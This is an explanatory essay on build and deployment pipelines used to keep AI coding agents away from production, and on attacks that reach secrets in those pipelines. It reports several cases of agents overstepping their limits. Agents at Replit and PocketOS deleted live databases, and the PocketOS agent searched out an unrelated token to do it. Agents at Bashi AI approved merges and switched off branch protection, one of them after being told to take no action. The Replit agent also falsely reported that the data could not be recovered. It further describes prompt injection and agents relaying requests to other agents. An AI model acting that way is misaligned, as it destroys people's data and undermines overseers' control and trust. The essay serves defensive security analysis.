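# Build and Deployment Pipelines as an Attack Surface When AI Agents Are Kept Out of Production

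## What a delivery pipeline is and why agents are kept behind it

A delivery pipeline is an automated series of steps that moves a change in a program's source code to the machines where people use the program. Developers usually call it a CI/CD pipeline, short for continuous integration (merging and testing small changes often) and continuous delivery (keeping the code ready to release at any time). These pipelines were common long before AI could write usable code. Engineers use them to avoid copying files onto servers by hand and to make it hard to release an untested change.

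More recently, pipelines have also become a way of containing AI. A coding agent is a program built around a language model that can read a codebase, edit files, run commands and work on a task for a long time without help. Many organisations let agents write code but deny them access to production, meaning the live systems and data that users depend on, so an agent can only propose changes. Automated tests and human reviewers check each proposal, and the pipeline deploys it with credentials that the agent never holds.

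How much protection this gives depends on where each credential is kept and on who or what can influence the machine that uses it. This is easiest to see by following a single change.

### One change, from request to release

GitHub Actions, the pipeline system of the code-hosting service GitHub, is a convenient example because GitHub's vocabulary is widely used. A project's files and their history live in a repository. Some of those files are workflows, which tell the pipeline what to run and on which event, such as someone proposing a change or the clock reaching a set time. Each workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job, as GitHub describes it, executes a series of steps on a runner. The runner is a computer, either a virtual machine that GitHub supplies or one that the organisation hosts itself.

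Suppose a developer at an online shop assigns GitHub's Copilot cloud agent to fix a rounding error in the invoice total. The agent starts in a temporary environment behind a firewall, reads the code, and edits two lines. Agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, can also work inside repositories, and their code now goes through the same automatic security scans as Copilot's, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

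At this point the agent acts under its own identity. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot appears as the author of the commit (the saved change), and the developer who set the task appears as co-author. The agent can push its work to only one branch (a parallel line of the code), and never to the default branch from which the shop builds its releases. It has a token for the repository, which GitHub revokes when the session ends, and any secrets that the team has deliberately placed in the agent's own environment. A secret is a password, key or token that the pipeline uses to reach another system. The agent does not receive the secrets that the repository or the organisation stores for its ordinary workflows.

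The edit now becomes a pull request, a proposed change that people and programs can examine before anyone merges it. By default, tests don't run on an agent's pull request until a person with write access to the repository has looked at the change and clicked a button. Approval is required because testing code means running it. A test workflow executes the proposed code on a runner, under the workflow's own identity, with a token that GitHub issues for that run and any secrets the workflow file passes along. An administrator can turn off the approval requirement, but GitHub warns that doing so may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Testing is therefore the earliest stage at which the agent's code and the pipeline's credentials can be on the same machine. Because this happens well before deployment, a reviewer who thinks of tests as harmless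 could easily approve the run without checking the code.

The next step is review, which is done under a human identity and needs no pipeline secrets. The host enforces review through branch protection, a set of rules for an important branch that might, for instance, forbid direct pushes or block a merge until the tests pass and someone has approved it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, these rules also apply to the agent, and the person who asked for the change cannot approve it. In the shop's case, a second developer has to read the two lines. Any such check, whether a test, a review or an approval, is called a gate.

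A person, not the agent, merges the agent's work. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* presents this step as keeping the final decision in human control. After the merge, the agent plays no part in the process, though its name stays in the project's history.

The merge is an event that triggers another workflow. A fresh runner fetches the source code and the outside packages it depends on, and builds them into an artifact, the package or image that will run. The workflow again acts under its own identity, now usually with a credential for the registry where the shop stores its artifacts. Many pipelines then attach a cryptographic signature so that a later system can check that the artifact is exactly the one the pipeline built. Signing requires either a private key that the pipeline stores as a secret or a certificate that it obtains for that one run. The signature shows where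 the artifact came from, but not whether the code inside is any good.

The last step is deployment. The runner logs in to the cloud provider that hosts the shop using a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. It commonly proves that identity in one of two ways. In the older method, an administrator creates a password or key at the cloud provider and stores a copy at GitHub as a secret, which the workflow presents on every run. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* documentation describes the alternative, which needs no stored secret. The organisation sets up trust between the two services in advance. Each run then proves which repository and workflow it belongs to, and the provider returns a token that is typically valid for minutes. Attackers have targeted both kinds of credential, but a stolen token soon expires, while a stolen key keeps working until someone notices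 the theft.

Whichever method the shop uses, the service account needs permission to replace the running version of the software. The two corrected lines reach customers through this account, which was not used to write or review them. Many teams release to a small share of users first, which adds more checks.

### Why agents do not get the keys

This is a long process for fixing a rounding error. An agent with the right password could have edited the live system directly and finished sooner, and some organisations have let agents do roughly that.

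GitHub says it restricts its agents because AI will make mistakes and some of them can't be undone. In a November 2025 post on the principles behind its agents, GitHub barred them from initiating any irreversible change without a human in the loop, and gave as an example that they are limited to pull requests. A reviewer can reject a bad pull request in a few minutes, but a bad command run on a live database can destroy it.

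Another worry is that outsiders can manipulate agents through prompt injection. They place text where an AI model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Coding agents are exposed to this because much of their work is reading bug reports, comments, documentation and web pages, many of them written by strangers. Microsoft lists prompt injection as a risk of the Copilot agent. The agent ignores comments from people without write permission, and GitHub strips out hidden characters before text reaches the model. Microsoft claims only that the filtering reduces the chance of hidden instructions getting through, which seems right, since visible text can also contain malicious instructions. If nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore hostile text, it is sensible to limit what the agent could do if it follows that text.

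The two deletions that people cite most often in this debate involved no attacker at all.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform that hosts software written by an agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates the deletion to 18 July. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Fortune reported matching figures.

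The agent used only credentials it was supposed to have. Replit at that time gave each app a single database for both development and live use, so the connection the agent used for building also gave it access to production. Lemkin writes that it had never occurred to him that the development and production databases could be the same. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so recovery was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as he reported the same day in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

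Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit has since built a small pipeline between its agent and production. According to Replit, the agent cannot modify the production database at all and reads live data only from a copy it cannot write to. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, for example by dropping a column, the change waits until the user publishes the app. The publishing system then flags anything that could remove data, lets the user try the app against a converted copy of the production database, and applies the change only after the user approves.

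The PocketOS case is more instructive because nobody had meant to give the agent access to production. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. When it ran into a credential that did not match, it decided to get past the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would let it delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

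The next day, Jer Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the account on which most retellings are based. He reported that a single request deleted the data in nine seconds, that the backups were lost too because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but his clients had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

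That account describes Friday's events accurately, but its ending is out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes Crane's 27 April post saying that Railway had recovered everything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. The company keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not customers request them, and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The incident disrupted PocketOS for a weekend, but the company ultimately lost no data. Versions of the story that end with the three-month-old backup omit this recovery.

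The two sides also disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect has full permissions and that Railway offers no way to restrict one. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, down to a single environment of a single project, and that this one had the widest scope available, though he concedes that the token creation screen did not make the choice obvious. In *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, Philip Balinov, an engineer at the security company Mondoo, gives a reading of Railway's documentation that fits both accounts. He writes that a customer could restrict a token to one environment but not to one kind of operation. A token confined to staging would therefore have saved the database, but Railway did not offer one that could manage domains without also being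 able to delete volumes.

Crane's title refers to the confession the agent wrote when he asked why it had done this. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked to explain itself composes a plausible explanation. The Replit agent's confident report that the data was beyond recovery was also plausible. Both cases do show that written instructions did not stop the agent. Lemkin had written his in capital letters, and Crane had project rules on top of Cursor's own standing instruction against destructive commands.

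Abdelwahab notes that Railway's API received a valid token and carried out the request, exactly as it would have for an automated job in a CI pipeline. Any person or program that presents a token of this type gets the authority attached to it. Until that week, deletions through the API took effect immediately, while deletions by human users in the dashboard were delayed for 48 hours and could be undone. Railway now applies the delay to both.

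### What the cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, six national cyber agencies from five countries published joint advice on AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's announcement (CISA, 2026) lists the six as CISA itself, the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, does not mention PocketOS, but parts of it read like a list of what was missing there.

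The agencies say organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should expire when the job is complete, rather than stay in a file for months. High-impact actions should require a just-in-time credential, issued for that occasion, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

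The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, before an agent carries them out. They also say that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, rather than leave that judgement to the agent. In both deletions, the agent judged whether to stop and ask.

The agencies also explain why an agent's good intentions would not be enough. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a trusted program with more authority to act for them. The audit log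 then shows a legitimate identity performing permitted actions.

The agencies do not prescribe pull requests or a CI/CD pipeline as the way to meet these demands. A pipeline is one of several options, though an obvious one, because it already separates proposing a change from executing it and has points where a person can reject the change. It also makes it unclear how to apply the advice on low-risk tasks. If a two-line edit to a repository will run in production an hour later, its risk depends on how good the gates in between are, even though the edit itself looks low-risk.

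The advice to route everything through the pipeline often comes from companies that sell security products, such as Mondoo, which sells tools for securing infrastructure. Balinov tells readers to "make CI/CD the only path to production": the agent writes code and opens pull requests, a human reviews them, the pipeline runs its tests and policy checks, and nothing reaches production from anyone's laptop. Vendors have an interest in this advice, but much of it is older than AI agents, and it would have worked at PocketOS, where the accident depended on a powerful token left on a developer's machine. But such essays tend to stop where the pipeline takes over, and they overlook that production credentials are still dangerous once they have moved there.

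Keeping agents behind a pipeline may move the risk rather than reduce it. Balinov himself writes that a compromised CI runner would have caused the same damage through the same gaps. A pipeline also fits the agencies' description of a confused deputy fairly well, since it uses high privileges to carry out whatever has passed its gates, on behalf of parties who may have almost none. The agent no longer has production credentials, but the pipeline does, and it takes in the agent's work all day.

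## What authority an agent keeps when it can only propose changes

One argument is that a pipeline only moves the risk, because the agent's code still reaches production. At the online shop, the Copilot agent could not log in to the cloud provider, but the two lines it wrote now run there and can read and write everything the invoice program can. A harmful line would have had the same access. On this view, taking the password away from the agent changes little beyond which account appears in the deployment log.

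The argument for limiting an agent to proposals is that somebody can reject a proposal before it takes effect. Nobody had that chance with the commands that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS. Google applied this reasoning to its own engineers before coding agents existed. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) blame many outages on human slips in production, such as typos and tests accidentally run against live systems. They propose making every production change through automation, a safe proxy or an audited emergency procedure. Anthropic argues similarly about AI in an engineering post, saying that defences inside the model will never be 100% effective and that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production.

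### Direct and indirect authority

An agent's direct authority is what its own credentials allow. Its indirect authority is what the pipeline, or another agent, will do with its output. At the shop, the Copilot agent has little direct authority because it can only read the repository and push to one branch. Its indirect authority extends to the live invoice system, except for changes that the gates stop.

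*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 security paper by Miller and Shapiro, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission.

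In David Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Karp gives the more everyday example of the file behind a home page. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read it, but every visitor sees its contents because the server sends them out. Someone who checked only the permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that authority can change while permissions stay the same, because it depends on how the intermediary program behaves. Changing a pipeline setting can have this effect. If the shop's administrator turns off the approval required before test runs, the agent's token doesn't change, but its code can now run on a machine that may hold secrets without anyone reading the code first.

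Miller and Shapiro also describe two ways to estimate authority. Tracing only who has access to what gives a cautious answer, either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Here the answer is "maybe", because the agent writes to a branch that the pipeline reads, and the pipeline writes to production. An analyst who also knows how the programs along that path behave can set a tighter limit on the agent's authority. The two sides differ mainly in which method they use. People who think the risk has only moved are tracing the connections, which are all still there, while those who think it has fallen are relying on the gates and so need evidence of how the gates behave.

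Organisations can also be wrong about an agent's direct authority. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examines twelve weeks of agent-driven development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Manji's agents worked through Manji's own GitHub account, which could approve changes, merge them and switch off branch protection. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by dependency bots, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on a human decision and others left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which.

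Written instructions didn't narrow the agents' authority at Bashi AI. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The company is tiny and was studying itself, but any team that lets agents use a developer's login could have the same problem.

### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, where the billing records were also stored. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and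 the compiler overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not simply be barred from writing in other directories, because customers had good reasons to ask for that. It could check for the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct originally and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

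Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

A pipeline also combines authority from two sources, because whoever proposes a change supplies the code and the organisation supplies the credentials. Hardy's remedy works fairly well for testing, since a test job can run with a token that gives no access to anything valuable. Deployment is harder, because its purpose is to run the proposer's code with the organisation's authority. Separating the credentials more carefully won't distinguish a good change from a bad one, so the gates have to do that.

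In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (May 2026), Goel, who works at Microsoft, calls pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms. Goel imagines a sandboxed development agent that can start workflows and read their logs. The workflows run with production credentials and deployment permissions, so the agent can use access that its sandbox doesn't give it. In this example, the agent follows malicious comments in a pull request and starts a deployment without proper approval.

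Goel's analysis is conceptual, and its three scenarios are deliberately generic. Goel also ran a small experiment in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 attempted four synthetic tasks, each ten times with a defence and ten times without. In the pipeline task, secrets leaked in all ten undefended runs and in none after Goel added a policy check. Goel presents these results as a sign that the risks can occur and does not estimate how common they are. Goel's imagined agent also has more direct authority than the one at the shop, where a person has to click before even the tests run. How far a pipeline amplifies an agent's privileges therefore depends on who can start each workflow and which credentials that workflow has.

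The agent is also a deputy, and one that is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make an attack on a model less likely or less damaging, because the model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. David C also passes on a simple rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. For an agent that reads bug reports from the public, this rule comes close to a propose-only arrangement, since on many open projects a stranger can open a pull request but cannot merge it.

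*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's authority often passes through a chain of people, programs and other agents. A malicious request can enter anywhere along that chain, inside a document or an email. The service at the end can check who is calling, but it can't determine whose text led to the call.

### When one agent asks another

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a confused deputy problem between two agents. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks a second agent that has it, and the second treats the request as a legitimate instruction. They consider language models especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They recommend passing on less authority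 at each handoff and checking authorisation again before every privileged action.

Anthropic saw a benign version of this in November 2025. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) gives the fuller of two accounts. The agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, handled routine incident response. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a post-incident report. When Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and his team assessed the agent, the worst outcome they could construct was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a restricted channel.

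Anthropic then moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, with no new tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before the human responder arrived. It used Slack to request a fix from another Claude instance that could write code and upload it for review. The fix became a pull request, which a human reviewed before it went to production.

Clinton tells the story slightly differently in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, where the agent asked the other instance to "push the fix" and a human review gate "caught" this. "Caught" suggests that the reviewer stopped something, while the fuller account reads as if the reviewer let the fix through. In both versions, a person stood between the request and production. But Clinton never describes the fix as harmful, so the case is poor evidence of how well that person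 would have spotted a harmful one.

It is better evidence about indirect authority. The upgrade did not change the agent's credentials, and the route through Slack was probably already open. The older model had not used that route, and the team's assessment, which covered the agent's own tools, had not included it. Clinton's lesson is to draw the boundary around access and actions, not around the model's instructions or what people believe it can do, and to count access to other agents as part of an agent's access. Anthropic has kept the behaviour, and agents now regularly send each other requests during its incident response, with people monitoring those requests.

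Clinton is describing Anthropic's own system, in articles that also promote the company's products. They leave it unclear how much code humans review. One says that a human reviews all the code from the internal coding system before it lands. The other says that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that people check a sample of the automated approvals. A similar request in a less critical part of the codebase might be reviewed only by other agents.

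### A model of the gates

Some simple arithmetic shows what gates can and can't do. Suppose that people and agents together propose N changes a month, and that a fraction p of them would do harm in production. Some harmful changes also enter behind the gates, for instance when an attacker gets code to run in the build system or steals a credential that the pipeline holds. Call the monthly number of these B. Then:

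**expected harmful deployments = N × p × P(all gates miss) + B**

P(all gates miss) is the probability that a harmful proposal gets past every gate. The numbers that follow are invented. If agents propose 10,000 changes a month and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, 10 of them are harmful. If the proposers had direct access to production and no gates, all 10 would take effect.

Google's 2020 book on secure systems recommends code review as one of several layers of defence. Suppose there are three gates, a test suite, an automated scan and a human reviewer, and each misses 20% of harmful changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same change is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. With 10 harmful changes proposed a month, 0.08 get through, or about one a year. If the misses are fully correlated, the second and third gates catch nothing that the first missed. The chance stays at 0.2,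 and 2 harmful changes get through each month, 25 times as many.

Even a small correlation between the gates' misses lets many more harmful changes through. Suppose that 5% of harmful changes contain a flaw that no gate can detect, that misses are independent for the rest, and that each gate still misses 20% overall. About 0.54 harmful changes a month then get through, nearly seven times as many as if all misses were independent, and almost all of them have the undetectable flaw.

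It is hard to know where a real team falls between these extremes. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that review agents read the code and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings. Manji notes that a person who works this way may miss whatever the agents missed. Clinton says that Anthropic's review agents, each with a narrow focus, do not share blind spots, but gives no measurement of this. Claude also writes most of the code they review, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Researchers have measured how much individual tests and reviewers catch, but those figures do not show how often the gates fail together.

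The last term, B, does not depend on the gates. In the table, B is 0.5 a month, another invented figure, and all three gates improve.

| Each gate misses | Total with independent gates | Total with fully correlated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 0% | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

If three independent gates each miss half as many bad changes, the number that get through all three falls by seven-eighths, but the total falls by only 12%. A team in that position would do better to spend its next month securing the pipeline's credentials than adding a fourth reviewer.

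B doesn't require an attacker. Between 29 September and 1 October, agents at Bashi AI repeatedly turned off a branch protection rule, merged a change and turned the rule back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Seventeen changes entered the main or production branch without prior approval, and four were never approved. Manji does not report that any were harmful, but a harmful one would have belonged in B, however good the reviewers were.

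In this model, a propose-only rule reduces risk as long as it adds less to B than the gates remove. Even fully correlated gates stop 8 of the 10 harmful changes, so the rule can add a good deal to B and still reduce risk. A company that already had a pipeline for its human engineers had much of B before it started using agents. But the model counts every harmful deployment equally, and someone who steals a deployment key can do far more damage than a bad pull request usually does.

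## How outsiders have got code to run in build systems

An attacker who gets code to run in a build system can add to B, the harmful changes that enter behind the gates.

Build systems already run code from many people. When the online shop's pipeline builds the invoice program, the runner executes not only the two lines the agent corrected but also the shop's tests, the installation scripts of outside packages, and ready-made steps that strangers maintain. The shop's servers then install the built program, and a company that sells software also passes it on to customers, so code that gets into the build reaches all of them under the company's name.

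GitHub's *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* describes a pattern in which attackers steal secrets, often after compromising a workflow, then use them to publish malicious packages and break into more projects. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026), guidance on hardening pipelines from Google's incident-response business, adds that attackers target security scanners, utility libraries and AI developer tools because these run with elevated privileges inside build pipelines.

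### The build server

The best-known attack on a build server is the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put malware on the server that compiled Orion. The malware altered the program during the build, so the developers' source code did not change. SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it out as a routine update.

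The security company FireEye found the back door in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, months after the first infected updates went out. Every customer who had installed one of those updates was exposed, but the intruders broke into only a small fraction of their networks, including those of several US government departments.

A more careful code review would not have caught the SolarWinds attack, because there was nothing wrong with the code under review. The attack also took patience and skill that few groups have, and later attackers have mostly used easier methods.

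### A component that the workflow calls

GitHub workflows usually include some steps, called actions, that are stored in other people's repositories. The workflow refers to an action by name and version, and the runner downloads and executes it on each run. The version is normally a tag, which is a label attached to one commit. Whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to a different commit, and every workflow that uses the tag will run the new code next time, with no change to its own files.

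In March 2025 an attacker substituted malicious code into tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists the files a pull request has touched. The code copied secrets from the runner's memory into the workflow's log. Public repositories have public logs, so anyone could read the secrets leaked there. The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because the action had begun contacting an unfamiliar address. A project that ran the action during the attack leaked secrets only if that run had access to any.

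The same thing happened on 18 May 2026 to two actions from a group called actions-cool. *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an attacker moved all 53 version tags of issues-helper to malicious commits, and about twenty minutes later moved all 15 tags of a sister action. Each malicious commit carried a message in the maintainer's usual style, but the timestamps showed the commits were fake, because the attacker had created all 53 in just over three minutes. None of them belonged to any branch of the project, so none had been reviewed in a pull request.

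The malicious code read secrets from the memory of the process that runs the workflow and sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Sharma, a co-founder of StepSecurity, published the finding the same day but did not say how many workflows ran the code, how many secrets were lost, or how the attacker gained control of the tags. GitHub disabled access to the repository, according to The Hacker News (2026). Socket, another security company, told the outlet that the hijack was probably linked to Mini Shai-Hulud, a campaign against packages on npm (the main registry for JavaScript code), because both sent stolen data to the same address.

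### The repository's own workflow files

An attacker can also target a project's own workflows, either by exploiting a badly chosen trigger or by using stolen credentials to add a new workflow.

GitHub's pull_request_target trigger causes the most trouble. On a public project, anyone can copy the repository, change the copy and propose the change back. The ordinary pull-request trigger runs a workflow on such a proposal without the project's secrets, but pull_request_target runs it in the context of the original repository, where secrets are available. Projects use pull_request_target for chores such as labelling new proposals, and it is safe as long as the workflow doesn't execute anything the proposer wrote. Many workflows do execute the proposer's code, usually to run the tests.

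In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, searched for such mistakes. According to InfoQ (2026), it got its code to run in five of the seven repositories it targeted, including the security scanner Trivy; Wiz, a cloud-security company, counts seven successes. On 1 March, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned open-source maintainers of an autonomous campaign and rated it high severity.

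A less skilled attacker followed with a campaign called prt-scan. On 2 April 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen drew attention to one of its accounts, which would open more than 475 malicious pull requests in 26 hours. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the campaign back through five earlier accounts to 11 March, three weeks before anyone reported it.

The attacker opened well over 500 pull requests across all six accounts. Wiz analysed more than 450 of them and found that under 10% had succeeded, or about 45 at most. The victims were mostly small hobby projects that lost only a token valid for that one run. A few lost more. Wiz verified thefts of keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS and for two web-hosting companies, and the attacker also compromised two npm packages that shared a maintainer.

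Sentry, OpenSearch and NixOS were among the larger projects that blocked the attack, using ordinary defences. Some projects require a maintainer to approve a newcomer's run before it starts, and others restrict which accounts or file changes can start a sensitive workflow.

In the Megalodon campaign on 18 May 2026, the day of the actions-cool hijack, attackers pushed 5,718 commits directly into 5,561 repositories in about six hours, without using pull requests. The commits looked like routine maintenance by a build bot, but they added or replaced workflow files so that later runs would send secrets to the attackers. According to StepSecurity, the targets were repositories with weak branch protection, where an account with write access could change the default branch without review. InfoStealers' *Megalodon*, a security vendor's analysis, links the campaign to infostealers, malware that collects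 saved passwords and tokens from people's computers.

The campaign was discovered through Tiledesk, an open-source live-chat platform. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that SafeDep, a security firm, traced the attack from malicious Tiledesk packages on npm. The attackers had changed Tiledesk's repository without touching its npm account, and the maintainer, unaware of the change, published several versions from the repository between 19 and 21 May. In total, 5,561 repositories received a malicious commit, but neither StepSecurity nor SecurityWeek reports how many of them lost secrets.

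### When pushing a branch is enough

Mandatory review of the default branch would have made Megalodon much harder, but it would not have stopped Gheist, which doesn't need anything to be merged. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes the attack, which Wiz has tracked since 15 September. The attacker feeds stolen GitHub tokens to a program that creates a new branch in every repository each token can open and adds a workflow to it. The push starts the workflow, which prints the repository's secrets into its log in a form that GitHub's automatic masking doesn't recognise. The program then downloads the log and deletes the run.

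By late October, McCarthy and Ramati had recovered more than 13,500 of these branches from more than 850 compromised accounts. The attack failed in public repositories, where GitHub has held workflow runs that look malicious since 28 July until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that the two researchers checked was still waiting for approval.

The hold does not cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves, and the runs there finished. Some organisations' own workflows also ran on the attacker's branches and logged in to AWS. The secrets the attacker could reach included those reserved for particular deployment environments, which are often production credentials. Hours after one set of intrusions, somebody used cloud credentials from the same organisation to list the contents of its secret store. *Private repos still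 leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) points out that Wiz does not say how that person got the credentials. Wiz also does not say how many private repositories lost secrets.

Gheist matters for the propose-only arrangement because that arrangement relies on pushes to a side branch being harmless. In a private repository where pushes start workflows and workflows can read secrets, a push can expose production credentials before a reviewer opens the change. The Copilot agent at the shop is better contained because a person must approve each workflow run. An agent that pushes with a developer's token, as Manji's agents did at Bashi AI, has no such check unless the organisation adds one.

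Gheist was one of several campaigns that autumn. Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, describes it alongside Testmetest, a separate campaign that also used stolen developer credentials to steal secrets and compromise workflows. Socket counted more than 500 accounts that had committed credential-stealing workflows since 7 October, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

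Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, gives figures from the security company Aikido on November's wfx-loot attack, with a rare count of both attempts and successes. The attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to test for write access in 61,764 repositories. The malware ran and sent secrets out in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%. More than 10,000 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the account's owner did not own but could write to, so one careless developer can expose several employers. The attacker also forged passing test results to get past branch protection, so requiring tests to pass adds little protection if anyone with a stolen token can report a pass.

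The proportion of targeted repositories that are harmed varies widely between campaigns. In GhostAction, an earlier campaign in September 2025, GitGuardian counted 3,325 secrets stolen from 817 repositories, about four per repository. A headline figure for repositories "hit" could mean anything from thefts on that scale to a pull request whose code never ran.

### What the usual defences leave open

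The standard advice for guarding against a hijacked action is to pin it, which means referring to it in the workflow by its full commit hash instead of a tag. A hash is a long number computed from the commit's contents, so nobody can change the code and keep the same hash. Sharma reports that in the actions-cool hijacking, only workflows pinned to a known good commit were unaffected.

Pinning an action keeps its code the same even if that code is malicious, so a team that updated its pin during the actions-cool attack would have locked in the malicious version. A pinned action can also download other code while it runs, including other actions it references by tag. Pinning gives no protection where the attacker writes the workflow, as in Megalodon and Gheist, or controls the build server, as at SolarWinds.

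Pinning an action to a commit can also delay security fixes. In June 2026 GitHub made its standard action for fetching a project's code refuse, by default, to fetch a stranger's code under the most commonly exploited triggers, and it extended the change to older versions of the action. A workflow that follows a version tag gets this protection when GitHub moves the tag, but one pinned to an earlier commit doesn't get it until somebody updates the pin. If a careful organisation maintains the action, following the tag may sometimes be safer than pinning, though it's hard to know in advance when.

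Teams often let a bot update their dependencies. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub (2026) explains that its update bot, Dependabot, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. That would have been long enough for the actions-cool attack, which was noticed within hours, but a quieter attack could easily go unnoticed for longer.

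Another defence is to give each workflow's token only the permissions it needs. This worked against prt-scan. Much of its code tried to create workflows or apply labels with tokens that lacked permission to do so. But limiting a token's permissions does not limit access to secrets. McCarthy and Ramati note that the Gheist workflow gave its own token no permissions and could still read every secret available to the run. A team that has tightened its token settings may therefore think it is safer than it is. Some workflows also need powerful permissions, such as the right to publish packages.

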